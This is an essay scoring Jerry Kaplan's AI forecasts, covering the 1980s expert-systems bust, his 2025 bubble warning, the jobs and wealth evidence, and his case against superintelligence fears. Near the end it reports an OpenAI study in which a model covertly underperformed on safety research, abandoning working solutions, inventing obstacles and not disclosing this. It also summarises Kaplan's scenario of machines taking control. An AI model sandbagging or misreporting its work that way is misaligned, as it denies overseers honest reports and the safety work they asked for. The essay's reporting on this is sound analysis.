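# Jerry Kaplan's forecasts about AI, from expert systems to generative AI, and how they have held up

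## Kaplan's career and his forecasts of boom and bust

Jerry Kaplan is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who has worked in or around artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1970s. He helped found one of the companies behind the AI boom of the 1980s, which collapsed, and has since written and lectured about where the technology is heading. His forecasts cover the booms and busts of AI investment, AI's effect on work and wealth, the supposed danger from superintelligence (machines far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task), and the future of generative AI (systems that learn from large collections of data to produce text, images, sound or software).

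Kaplan studied history and philosophy of science at the University of Chicago and then earned a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania, according to The Wall Street Transcript's *Jerry Kaplan*. Lehmann (2026) writes in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that he received the doctorate in 1979 and that it was among the first in AI. In 1981 he co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems. He then co-wrote an early personal organiser at the software company Lotus, and later started GO Corporation, which made tablet computers, and the auction site Onsale. His books include *Startup* (1995), a memoir of GO, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), on jobs and wealth, and a 2024 guide to generative AI. He teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI.

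### Expert systems and what Teknowledge sold

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules, taken from human specialists, to a narrow problem. It stores rules and facts, and code called an "inference engine" works out which rules apply to each case. A well-known early example was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives one of MYCIN's rules. If the patient has meningitis and serious burns, the laboratory saw no organisms in the stained culture, and the infection may be bacterial, the program records "suggestive evidence" that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the causes.

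Suppose a doctor enters the details of a badly burned patient with meningitis and a clear stain. The engine takes those three facts from the doctor's answers. If a different rule determines whether the infection may be bacterial, the engine runs that rule first. Once all the conditions hold, the engine adds *Pseudomonas* to the list of suspects, and further rules choose drugs to match the list. The rule would add nothing for a patient without burns. All the medical expertise is in the rules, which somebody has to get from specialists and write down. Where that had been done well, the results were good. MYCIN's recommendations, for example, were about as accurate as a physician's.

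Removing MYCIN's medical rules leaves a general engine, which a customer can fill with rules about oil wells or insurance claims. The industry called such a product a shell. Denny Brown, an early Teknowledge employee, recalled that S.1, one of the company's main products, descended from an emptied version of MYCIN. His account appears in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), the transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers.

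Kaplan was one of Teknowledge's twenty founders. The company began by selling education. Brown described one-day briefings for executives, a one-week overview, a five-week intensive course and a six-month programme that at its peak had 24 participants from around the world. In 1984 the company released M.1, a shell for personal computers, at $12,000, a fifth of the price of a leading competitor's product. Phillips says that salesmen who lacked time to prepare a proper demonstration showed corporate buyers a program that matched wine to a meal, which failed to impress the buyers. S.1, a larger and more expensive product for workstations, was incompatible with M.1, so customers who outgrew M.1 had to rewrite all their rules.

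Teknowledge still raised money easily. General Motors bought 11% of the company for $3 million in 1984, and Procter & Gamble and the telephone company Nynex also invested. In March 1986 Teknowledge went public at $13 a share, or 81 times its annualised operating earnings.

### Why the 1980s boom collapsed

Forecasters at the time expected a very large market. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and a year later the projection for 1990 was $800 million. For AI as a whole, Phillips found 1986 projections for 1990 that ran from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue came to around $400 million, so the most cautious of these forecasts was five times too high and the boldest thirty times. (Phillips warns that figures for the industry's size varied widely even between reputable magazines.)

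Phillips blames the business more than the science. The companies thought they were selling software, which costs almost nothing to copy. But customers could rarely fill a shell with useful rules without help, so the companies ended up selling consulting, where revenue grows only as fast as the staff. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Many of the products also relied on Lisp, a programming language popular in universities but rarely used by corporate computing departments, and they often ran on expensive specialised machines just as companies were buying ordinary personal computers. Teknowledge recognised the problem with Lisp early and announced at the end of 1985 that it would drop the language. It still lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988, when a rival's shell was on sale for $99. Around the end of that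 year, it merged with a manufacturing-systems company.

Expert systems also had a technical problem. Douglas Lenat, another Teknowledge founder, told the museum's meeting that he had warned at the time that they would fail to scale up. Every new rule has to be consistent with the existing ones. If the work of adding a rule grows in proportion to the number of existing rules, the total work grows with the square of that number, so a system with ten times as many rules takes about a hundred times the effort. Lenat also blamed himself and his colleagues for being over-optimistic and for training people who were less able than MYCIN's builders. Those people built poor systems, he said, which left companies with "a bad taste for expert systems".

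The technology still had some use. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* credited XCON, a program that chose the parts for Digital Equipment's computers, with saving the company $25 million a year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called expert systems "mildly successful in industrial applications" but noted that the industry's expectations had not come true. That seems about right, since the bust was a failure to meet forecasts and some of the programs remained worth their cost.

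Kaplan's own predictions during the boom are harder to establish. *The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, 1984), an article for the field's own magazine, was meant to guide researchers around an AI community that now included the press, financiers and entrepreneurs. Its abstract describes how the promise of practical applications had "slowly become reality" and contains no forecast of a boom or a bust.

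Kaplan explained the collapse four decades later, at a public discussion in October 2025. He said that expert systems had not been good enough to do what was promised, and that Teknowledge's business model had rested on incorrect assumptions (Computer History Museum, *Is Today's AI Boom Different?*, 2025). Lenat's account supports the technical explanation, and Phillips's supports the commercial one. But Kaplan was speaking with hindsight, so his explanation does not count as a successful forecast.

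Kaplan had left Teknowledge before its worst year. In 1987 he founded GO to build a computer that people would write on with a pen. The company failed, which Phillips attributes to founders and investors who were too enthralled by the product to consider what the market needed. Tablets became a mass product after Apple launched the iPad in 2010, so Kaplan had been right about the product but more than twenty years early.

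### The October 2025 forecast

Kaplan's clearest forecast of a bust came at the same museum event, on 7 October 2025. Asked whether the present boom differs from earlier ones, he answered, "It's different just like last time." According to the BBC's *'It's going to be really bad'*, he told the audience that he had lived through four bubbles, and that this one worried him more because so much more money was at stake than in the dot-com boom. He said that when it breaks, "it's going to be really bad, and not just for people in AI", and that it is "going to drag down the rest of the economy". He gave no date or probability for the bust.

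Kaplan named some signs of a speculative boom: companies announce big projects before they have the capital for them, and small investors clamour to get in. He also predicted a "man-made ecological disaster" of data centres rusting in deserts after their builders and investors have gone.

Worry about a bubble was common that week. The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had just warned of one, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that parts of AI were "kind of bubbly". Kaplan went further than most, saying flatly that the bubble would burst and take the wider economy down with it.

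Fourteen months later it had not burst. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, would be among the first companies to feel a collapse in spending. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. These results are strong evidence that the spending continues, but weaker evidence that it is wise. Nvidia invests in some of its own customers, and the BBC reported that critics in Silicon Valley called such deals "circular financing".

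The accounts of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, are better evidence of whether AI can pay for itself. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue. (A net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Teknowledge's loss in 1988 was about 70% of its revenue. Customers are paying for AI this time, unlike in the 1980s boom that Kaplan lived through, when fewer arrived than expected.

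The same accounts contain something very like his first warning sign. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can meet these commitments only if sales keep growing fast, and quarter-on-quarter growth had already slowed to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimated that building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, a modest gain because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings it to about 0.6%. If a bust only reversed those gains, the loss would hurt, but it would be much smaller than the roughly 4% fall in US output in the recession of 2007 to 2009. For Kaplan's "really bad" to come true, the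 damage would probably have to spread in some other way, such as through losses at lenders or a fall in share prices to well below where the boom began. The web of deals between AI companies and their suppliers makes that possible, but Furman's figures don't show that it is likely.

Observers in late 2026 disagreed about what stage the boom had reached. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, wrote on 23 October that a dangerous bubble was still building. Six days later, in *Economist Dean Baker explains why AI Bubble is starting to POP!*, Graham and Janis (2026) presented the economist Dean Baker's case that it had begun to burst, with mounting debt and doubtful returns as the warning signs.

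Kaplan's forecast of a bust could therefore still come true, as could his prediction about rusting data centres, which depends on it. Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, told the BBC that bubbles are very hard to time and that nobody can be certain they were in one until it has burst. An investor who sold in October 2025 because of Kaplan's warning would have had no guidance from him on when to buy back.

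### How to score a forecast

Five verdicts cover Kaplan's forecasts:

- "Borne out" means that events have matched what he said.
- "Partly borne out" means that a substantial part of the forecast came true and another part did not.
- "Not borne out" means that the date has passed without the event, or that events have gone the other way.
- "Still open" means that the forecast is clear enough to test and that time has not yet settled it.
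- "Too vague to score" means that people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it had come true.

Many of his forecasts, including the one about the bubble, have no date or probability. A forecast without a date is almost impossible to get wrong. Suppose a booming industry has a one in ten chance of a crash in any given year. The chance of at least one crash within twenty years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Anyone who predicts a crash "some day" will probably be right, but this shows very little foresight.

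Kaplan gave no probability when he said "It's going to be really bad", so nobody knows whether he meant 60% or 95%. Without one, his forecast can't be given a Brier score, the usual measure for forecasts with probabilities. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who gave a crash by the end of 2026 a 60% chance would score 0.36 if no crash came, and someone who gave it 95% would score about 0.90. Over many forecasts, the scores distinguish good judgement from mere boldness.

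Each of Kaplan's forecasts should be judged by its own wording. He said that the bust would drag down the rest of the economy. If AI shares crash while other industries keep growing, that forecast will be only partly right, however large the crash. If a recession has an unrelated cause and the AI companies survive it, the recession will not count in his favour.

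## Forecasts about jobs and wealth, 2015 to 2017

Kaplan set out his main forecasts about work and wealth in *Humans Need Not Apply*, which Yale University Press published on 3 September 2015, a decade before he warned of a crash. He argues that AI will make society much richer, but that most of the new wealth will go to people who already own assets and that many workers will suffer along the way. Gilbey (2015), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, judged that it was as much about society and economics as about computing.

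### The argument of the book

Kaplan divides the new machines into two kinds. "Synthetic intellects" are programs that find patterns in huge amounts of data and use them to predict and act. getAbstract, a book-summary service, gives the example of the automatic trading programs that contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. "Forged laborers" combine sensors with moving parts to do physical work. Together they threaten both office and manual jobs. Large language models, the systems trained mainly on text that now power ChatGPT and Claude, are synthetic intellects by this definition, though ChatGPT was not released until seven years later.

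In *Humans Need Not Apply*, a 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council in New York with the same title as his book, Kaplan (2016) described AI as a continuation of automation, in which an owner buys a machine to do what workers did before. Economists call this substituting capital for labour. The machine makes the workers' skills obsolete, and the savings go to whoever could afford to buy it. In the Industrial Revolution, weavers lost their work and mill owners got rich. This time, he expected the winners to be companies such as Google and Facebook.

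Suppose a firm pays ten bookkeepers $50,000 a year each, then buys software for $100,000 a year that does the work of eight of them. The wage bill falls by $400,000 a year. The firm keeps $300,000 of that, the software company gets the rest, and the eight bookkeepers have to look for other work.

Kaplan thought that competition often fails to shrink the firm's gain, even though a rival with the same software could pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. According to Brookings' *Humanizing an inhuman future*, his example was Amazon, which grew so large that it could store goods all over the country and offer fast, free delivery that smaller sellers couldn't match.

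In *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*, Kaplan noted that productivity had risen since about 1970 while wages stagnated, and he saw no reason for workers to expect their pay to keep up. A bookkeeper's computer is vastly faster than an adding machine, he argued, but the bookkeeper is not working any harder. He concluded that "assets, not labor" were becoming the main source of prosperity, and he described the workers whom automation would displace as "most of the population".

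At the Carnegie Council, he said the change would come "in the next couple of decades", or by about 2036. He thought this speed was the danger. He said that if the Industrial Revolution had taken 20 years instead of 200, there would have been mass starvation, with plenty of food and nobody able to pay for it.

### His remedies

Kaplan did not want to slow automation down, since it creates the wealth. He wanted to change who gets it, mostly through markets.

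Kaplan proposed a "job mortgage" for workers whose skills lose their value. A private lender would pay for training and be repaid only from a share of the worker's later income, which secures the loan as a house secures an ordinary mortgage. The lender would therefore care whether the training leads to a job. Kaplan's example was that in 2016 nobody would lend for a law degree but somebody would lend for nursing. In the version Brookings describes, an employer that expects to need the skill sponsors the trainee. If no job follows, the trainee repays only part of the loan and the employer pays the rest.

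To reduce the concentration of wealth, Kaplan wanted more people to own shares. Porchlight Books' *Jack Covert Selects* describes his "public benefit index", a government-certified measure of how widely people own a company. Companies with many owners would pay less tax, and Americans would choose where to invest some of their Social Security money, according to *The Economist*'s review of *Humans Need Not Apply* in the *Star Tribune*. He also told the Carnegie Council that he favoured a basic income or a negative income tax.

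Kaplan argued that none of this requires taking money from the rich. He put America's assets at $225 trillion and expected them to double in about 40 years, as he said output always had. (Output per person has grown at about that rate, but total output has grown faster.) Doubling in 40 years means growth of about 1.75% a year, so the first year's new assets would be worth about $3.9 trillion, or roughly $12,000 for every American. The government could distribute part of this as it appears, for example through low-interest loans for investment. But the new assets are mostly gains on things people already own, such as shares and houses. To give them to other people, the government would have to tax the owners or persuade companies to issue shares more widely, so the conflict he hoped to avoid would return in a milder form.

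In its commentary, Brookings called proposals of this kind useful but far too small for the change that Kaplan himself had described.

### The essay of January 2017

Kaplan sounded more optimistic in "Artificial Intelligence: Think Again", an essay in the January 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the computing profession's main magazine. He spent much of it arguing against fear of superintelligence. He conceded that AI would probably make it possible to automate "many or most of today's jobs", but saw "no reason to believe the historical pattern of job creation will cease". More than 90% of American workers farmed two hundred years ago, and about 2% do now. The rest found other work because automation made society richer, and richer people buy more goods and services.

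This is consistent with the book's forecast about jobs. Kaplan had already told the Carnegie Council that "a lot of people are going to lose their jobs" and, later in the same hour, that there would be "plenty of jobs". He meant that the losses and the new jobs would come to different people at different times. In the essay, he again warned that such transitions can take a long time and cause serious hardship.

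Kaplan's forecast about wealth changed more. The essay does not discuss who gets the gains, which was half of the book's subject. Kaplan instead imagined a society of "well-paid professional artisans", designers, caregivers and advisers. If most people can earn a good living that way, he was wrong to declare in *Pacific Standard* that labour had lost its struggle with capital. If wealth piles up among a few owners, the artisans will depend on them as customers.

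Kaplan himself had also pointed out a gap in the historical argument. Farm work took two centuries to shrink, but he expected AI to bring a similar change in a couple of decades. The history is good evidence that new jobs eventually appear, but much weaker evidence that they will appear quickly enough to replace the ones AI eliminates.

### Total employment

Ten years after the book, most Americans who want a job have one. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and 59.3% of adults were in work, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). In 2015, unemployment averaged 5.3% and the same share of adults were in work. The population has aged since then and more of it has retired, so the unchanged share slightly understates how well employment has held up.

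Hiring has slowed recently. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that the Labor Department had cut its figures for September and October by 78,000. One weak autumn is little evidence of AI's effect on jobs, and the figures do not separate jobs that AI can do from jobs it can't.

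*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, did separate them. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could take on. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. They found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI across the economy.

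Kaplan has so far been right that employment would survive. But the forecast is still open, because he said jobs would remain plentiful even after machines could do most of today's work. Employers have not yet automated nearly that much, and the period he forecast is only half over.

His examples of new jobs have held up less well. He told the Carnegie Council that people would make a living as Bitcoin miners. Bitcoin mining did become an industry, but largely one of warehouses full of machines with few staff, which supports his argument about capital better than his argument about jobs.

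### Entry-level workers

The same payroll records contain the best evidence that the transition is hurting some workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. The exposed jobs therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if employment in them had grown as fast as in the least exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

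These findings are compatible with healthy total employment because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them were in the exposed occupations. The shortfall is at most about 1.2% of the jobs in the sample.

Kaplan had expected people to lose jobs they already held. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people are instead failing to get hired, and that departures from jobs exposed to AI fell. They also separated uses of Claude in each occupation that replace a person's work from those that assist it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where replacement was common, but held steady or rose where assistance was common. This makes AI a more plausible cause, since a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

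Iscenko and Curto Millet offer the main rival explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument can be checked against dates. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply. Nearly half of the fall in young people's employment in the study's two main examples, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a business version of ChatGPT that August. Few companies could have reorganised their staff around a chatbot by then.

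They use arithmetic to explain the concentration among the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. In every older group, people who age in replace those who age out. A general hiring freeze would therefore look as if it targeted young workers.

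The timing argument is strong for 2022 and early 2023, but it has weakened since. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, hardly moved from 18%. (They concede that their measure of sensitivity, which comes from rate changes before 2020, may miss some of the effect on office work.)

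Education is a more serious problem for the Stanford result. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18% to 9%. If AI is replacing the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The payroll sample may also overstate the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey.

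The newest challenge is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). The paper examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, and found no jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. This is in tension with the Stanford finding but doesn't refute it, because a computer science graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop counts as employed in the paper's figures, while the payroll records show one fewer young programmer.

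OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's summary that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story". That is fair, though the nationwide effect is probably well below 19%. Kaplan's forecast of a painful transition has partly come true. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not put large numbers of established workers out of a job, and it has harmed far fewer people than "most of the population".

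### Wealth and labour's share of income

Wealth was already becoming more concentrated when Kaplan forecast that AI would concentrate it. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 1% of American households held about 23% of household wealth in 1989, about 30% in 2015 and just under 32% in late 2025. Their share rose by nearly 0.3 percentage points a year before the book and by less than 0.2 a year after it. The poorest half's share rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 2.5% in late 2025, helped by rising house prices. Kaplan had told the Carnegie Council to expect "an acceleration of income inequality". These figures measure wealth rather than income, but they show no acceleration.

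The labour share fits his forecast better. It is the share of business output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and most of the rest goes to owners. In American businesses outside farming, it had fallen to about 54% by late 2025, roughly three percentage points below its 2015 level and the lowest since the series began in 1947.

How much of this is due to AI? The labour share has been falling since about 2000, and economists have blamed competition from imports, the market power of large companies and weaker unions, as well as automation. Kaplan himself gave unions much of the credit for the rising wages of the mid-twentieth century. Nor do the payroll records suggest that AI has cut pay, since base salaries in exposed and unexposed jobs have moved much alike. (Those records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid work.)

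AI has contributed most clearly to the concentration of wealth through the stock market since 2022. The richest 1% own about half of the shares held by American households, so the gains from a boom in AI shares go largely to them. Nvidia, with its huge profits, is the kind of company Kaplan had in mind. If the bust he now predicts arrives, it will undo some of this concentration.

Kaplan's forecast has partly held up. Income has shifted from workers to owners, as he predicted, but AI has so far contributed only a little, and only recently. He has since softened his view, and in 2024 he suggested that AI may narrow some gaps in pay.

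### Which work is safest

In his January 2017 essay, Kaplan also wrote that automation replaces tasks, not whole jobs. He considered workers to be at risk if their tasks are repetitive or well defined, with a clear-cut goal. Workers are much safer, in his view, if they deal with novel problems in chaotic surroundings or if their work depends on real human emotion. He gave similar advice in a discussion on Product Hunt's *Humans Need Not Apply* page, telling a reader to do things that "really require human attention or interaction".

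The point that AI automates specific tasks rather than entire occupations has become close to standard. Brynjolfsson also made it in Business Today's *The AI hiring crisis* (2026).

His point about human contact has also held up. Kaplan had contrasted a bank teller, whom a machine can replace, with an entrepreneur who must win an investor's trust. In the Stanford study, bank tellers, filing clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists score high on exposure to AI, while family therapists and mental health social workers score low. Work in unpredictable physical surroundings has been safe too. TIME reported that employment of health aides and maintenance workers had held steady or grown.

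The rule fails for a large part of skilled office work. Young people's employment has fallen in software development, among other occupations, though writing a program for a new problem is hardly repetitive. Kaplan also listed designers and "advisors of every sort" among promising careers, and generative AI now produces designs and gives advice on almost anything. He had doubted that machines would get this far, and he objected when a member of the Carnegie audience mentioned a speaker who said that machines could learn to compose music and write stories.

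Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. This may be a better dividing line than Kaplan's between routine and novel work. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, though this link is only suggestive because it fades once the researchers adjust for education. Experienced workers have done better where tacit knowledge matters. A language model can often handle a new problem if the knowledge needed to solve it is already written down. That would explain why a junior programmer is more exposed than a plumber, which Kaplan's distinction does not. His forecast was right about clerks and carers but wrong about much creative and technical work.

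### Self-driving cars

Driving was Kaplan's favourite example of a skill that machines were about to master. In January 2016 he asked the Carnegie audience who had ridden in a self-driving car, and a couple of people raised their hands. He said that if he came back in two years, half of them would. He rarely gave a forecast both a date and a number, but this one was not borne out, even by his generous definition of a self-driving car. He counted Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to watch the road. Tesla had sold fewer than 300,000 cars worldwide by the end of 2017, so it is very unlikely that half of any ordinary audience had been in one with Autopilot on.

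Kaplan was still optimistic in *AI's PR Problem*, an MIT Technology Review essay of 3 March 2017, in which he wrote that your car would "soon" drive you to the office. The technology does work, since by 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities. But those are taxis, and nearly ten years after the essay most American commuters still drive themselves. That is too long to count as "soon", so this forecast was not borne out either. In 2016 Kaplan had mentioned taxi drivers as people who might be left with nothing to do, but TIME found that they were among the workers whose employment was steady or growing.

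## The case against fearing superintelligence, 2016 to 2026

Kaplan expected AI to disrupt many people's working lives, but he had no patience with the larger fear that superintelligent machines might escape control and kill everyone. When a member of his Carnegie Council audience raised it in January 2016, Kaplan called the idea "complete nonsense". He gave his reasons in his January 2017 essay for Communications of the ACM and in "AI's PR Problem", his MIT Technology Review essay of that March. They come down to four claims:

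- AI's recent successes came from a collection of separate tools and were not progress towards general intelligence.
- Machines have no minds or wishes, so "there is no 'they'" to rise up.
- Machines misbehave because people design them badly, and engineering standards can prevent this.
- Few AI researchers share the fear.

### Separate tools or general intelligence

Kaplan's evidence for the first claim was that each famous success worked differently. The Google program that won at Go in 2016 was not a refined version of the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A car's lane-departure warning has little in common with its route planner. In a second Carnegie Council talk, in December 2016, Kaplan compared the public to people who can't see into a kitchen full of gadgets and imagine a mechanical chef inside. He likened the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI),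 a machine that matches or exceeds human ability at most intellectual tasks, to medieval attempts to turn lead into gold. He would not rule out AGI over a century or two, but said it would "require something very different than what we're doing today".

This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it dated quickly. In December 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one learning algorithm, though it needed separate training for each game. Large language models are much more general. A single model can translate, write software and answer legal questions, and some can control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

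Mathematics is a harder test, because nobody has written down the answer to an open problem. In October 2026, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. A month later, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

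In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, Kaplan attributed AI's wins at chess and Go, and the discovery of thousands of software flaws by Anthropic's Mythos model, to an ability to explore possibilities "quickly and systematically". That ability could account for some of AI's mathematical results, since a program can disprove a conjecture by trying candidates until it finds a counterexample. But counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results that djbinder found among the top 300 problems, a smaller share than in human work. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that even the counterexample AI found to that conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was highly unlikely to turn up by brute force.

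The first claim was therefore not borne out. Nor did general-purpose models require something very different from the methods of 2016. They are neural networks that find patterns in very large collections of data, which is how Kaplan described machine learning to his Carnegie audience. But many researchers have shared his doubts about existing methods. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a 2025 report, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Kaplan had already made some concessions about general intelligence in his 2024 book.

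### "There is no 'they'"

Kaplan blamed films and showmanship for the belief that machines might turn on people. IBM gave Watson, its quiz-playing program, a voice that sounded pleased when it won at *Jeopardy!*, and Kaplan thought this led viewers to read too much into the win. He told the Carnegie Council that a laundry-folding robot might learn how its owner likes socks folded, but it would never wake up wanting to play "the fine concert halls of Europe".

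No experiment can yet settle whether a machine has experiences. Kaplan more or less agreed in December 2016, when he called it "fundamentally a religious question" because nobody knows what consciousness is, even in people. That part of his claim is too vague to score. But researchers can check whether a machine pursues goals that nobody gave it, and safety depends on how it behaves, whether or not it feels anything.

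Late in *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), Kaplan had imagined intelligent machines gradually gaining control. In a passage quoted by a Goodreads reader, he wrote that they would cooperate with people "as long as they need us". He thought that once they could design, repair and reproduce themselves, they might "farm us or keep us on a preserve", in such comfort that few people would want to leave. They would be as indifferent to people as people are to worms, or as fond of people as people are of pets. He added that this was unlikely to happen soon enough to concern his readers. Elsewhere in the book, he described a nearer danger, in which the law lets machines own assets and the economy goes "motoring on without us".

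About sixteen months later, in 2017, he wrote that worries about robots taking over were "misguided at best", and he treated machines' lack of a mind as a reason not to worry. But his book had already described machines without minds that ran people's lives. Kaplan guessed that they would keep humans around to make art, because they could not experience love or suffering themselves. The different timescales explain some of the change in his view, since the preserve belongs to a distant future.

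Some of Kaplan's opponents think the preserve is too hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a similar idea in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the human wish to protect nature a "weird contingent drive" and expect an AI to end up with strange drives of its own instead.

In his Persuasion essay, Kaplan put the claim in testable form: computers "simply don't have intentions and goals independent of what they are instructed to do". *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports evidence that complicates this claim. OpenAI staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in some safety research, without the model disclosing that it had done so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when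 OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16% when it framed the work as making AI more capable.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. Astra departed from its instructions in a consistent direction without being asked to, so the testable part of Kaplan's claim has not held up, although none of this shows that Astra has a mind.

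### What AI researchers thought

Kaplan's fourth claim, made in 2017, was that fear of superintelligence was "not widely shared by AI researchers". A survey from the previous year seemed to support him. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked the fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. But Etzioni had asked about timing, and a researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years may still fear it.

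In three surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences directly about the danger. They also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Combined forecast: even chance of such machines by |
|---|---|---|---|
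| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |

The typical researcher was more hopeful than afraid, as Kaplan supposed. But a median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or higher. Kaplan recommended civil engineering as a model for AI safety, and civil engineers would not open a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse.

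The 2016 survey also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm. About 70% of those who answered thought he had identified at least a moderately important problem. In all three surveys, fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, so the true level of concern could be lower. Kaplan's claim was partly right, since most researchers did not expect disaster, but many took the possibility seriously even in 2016.

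He had also said that the people in machine learning who over-promised were mostly "quite young", and that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were speaking outside their expertise. These claims became harder to defend in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

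### The 2026 reply to Miotti

Kaplan wrote the Persuasion essay in response to Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty banning superintelligence. Kaplan denied that machines will form their own goals and argued against two other ideas that he thinks the case for a ban relies on.

Kaplan argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like "beauty" or "virtue" than something people can measure and compare between humans and machines. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that there are several separate intelligences. He has held this view since at least January 2016, when he said that the notion of intelligence as a measurable quantity was "fatally flawed" and mocked the idea of a machine with an IQ of 6,000.

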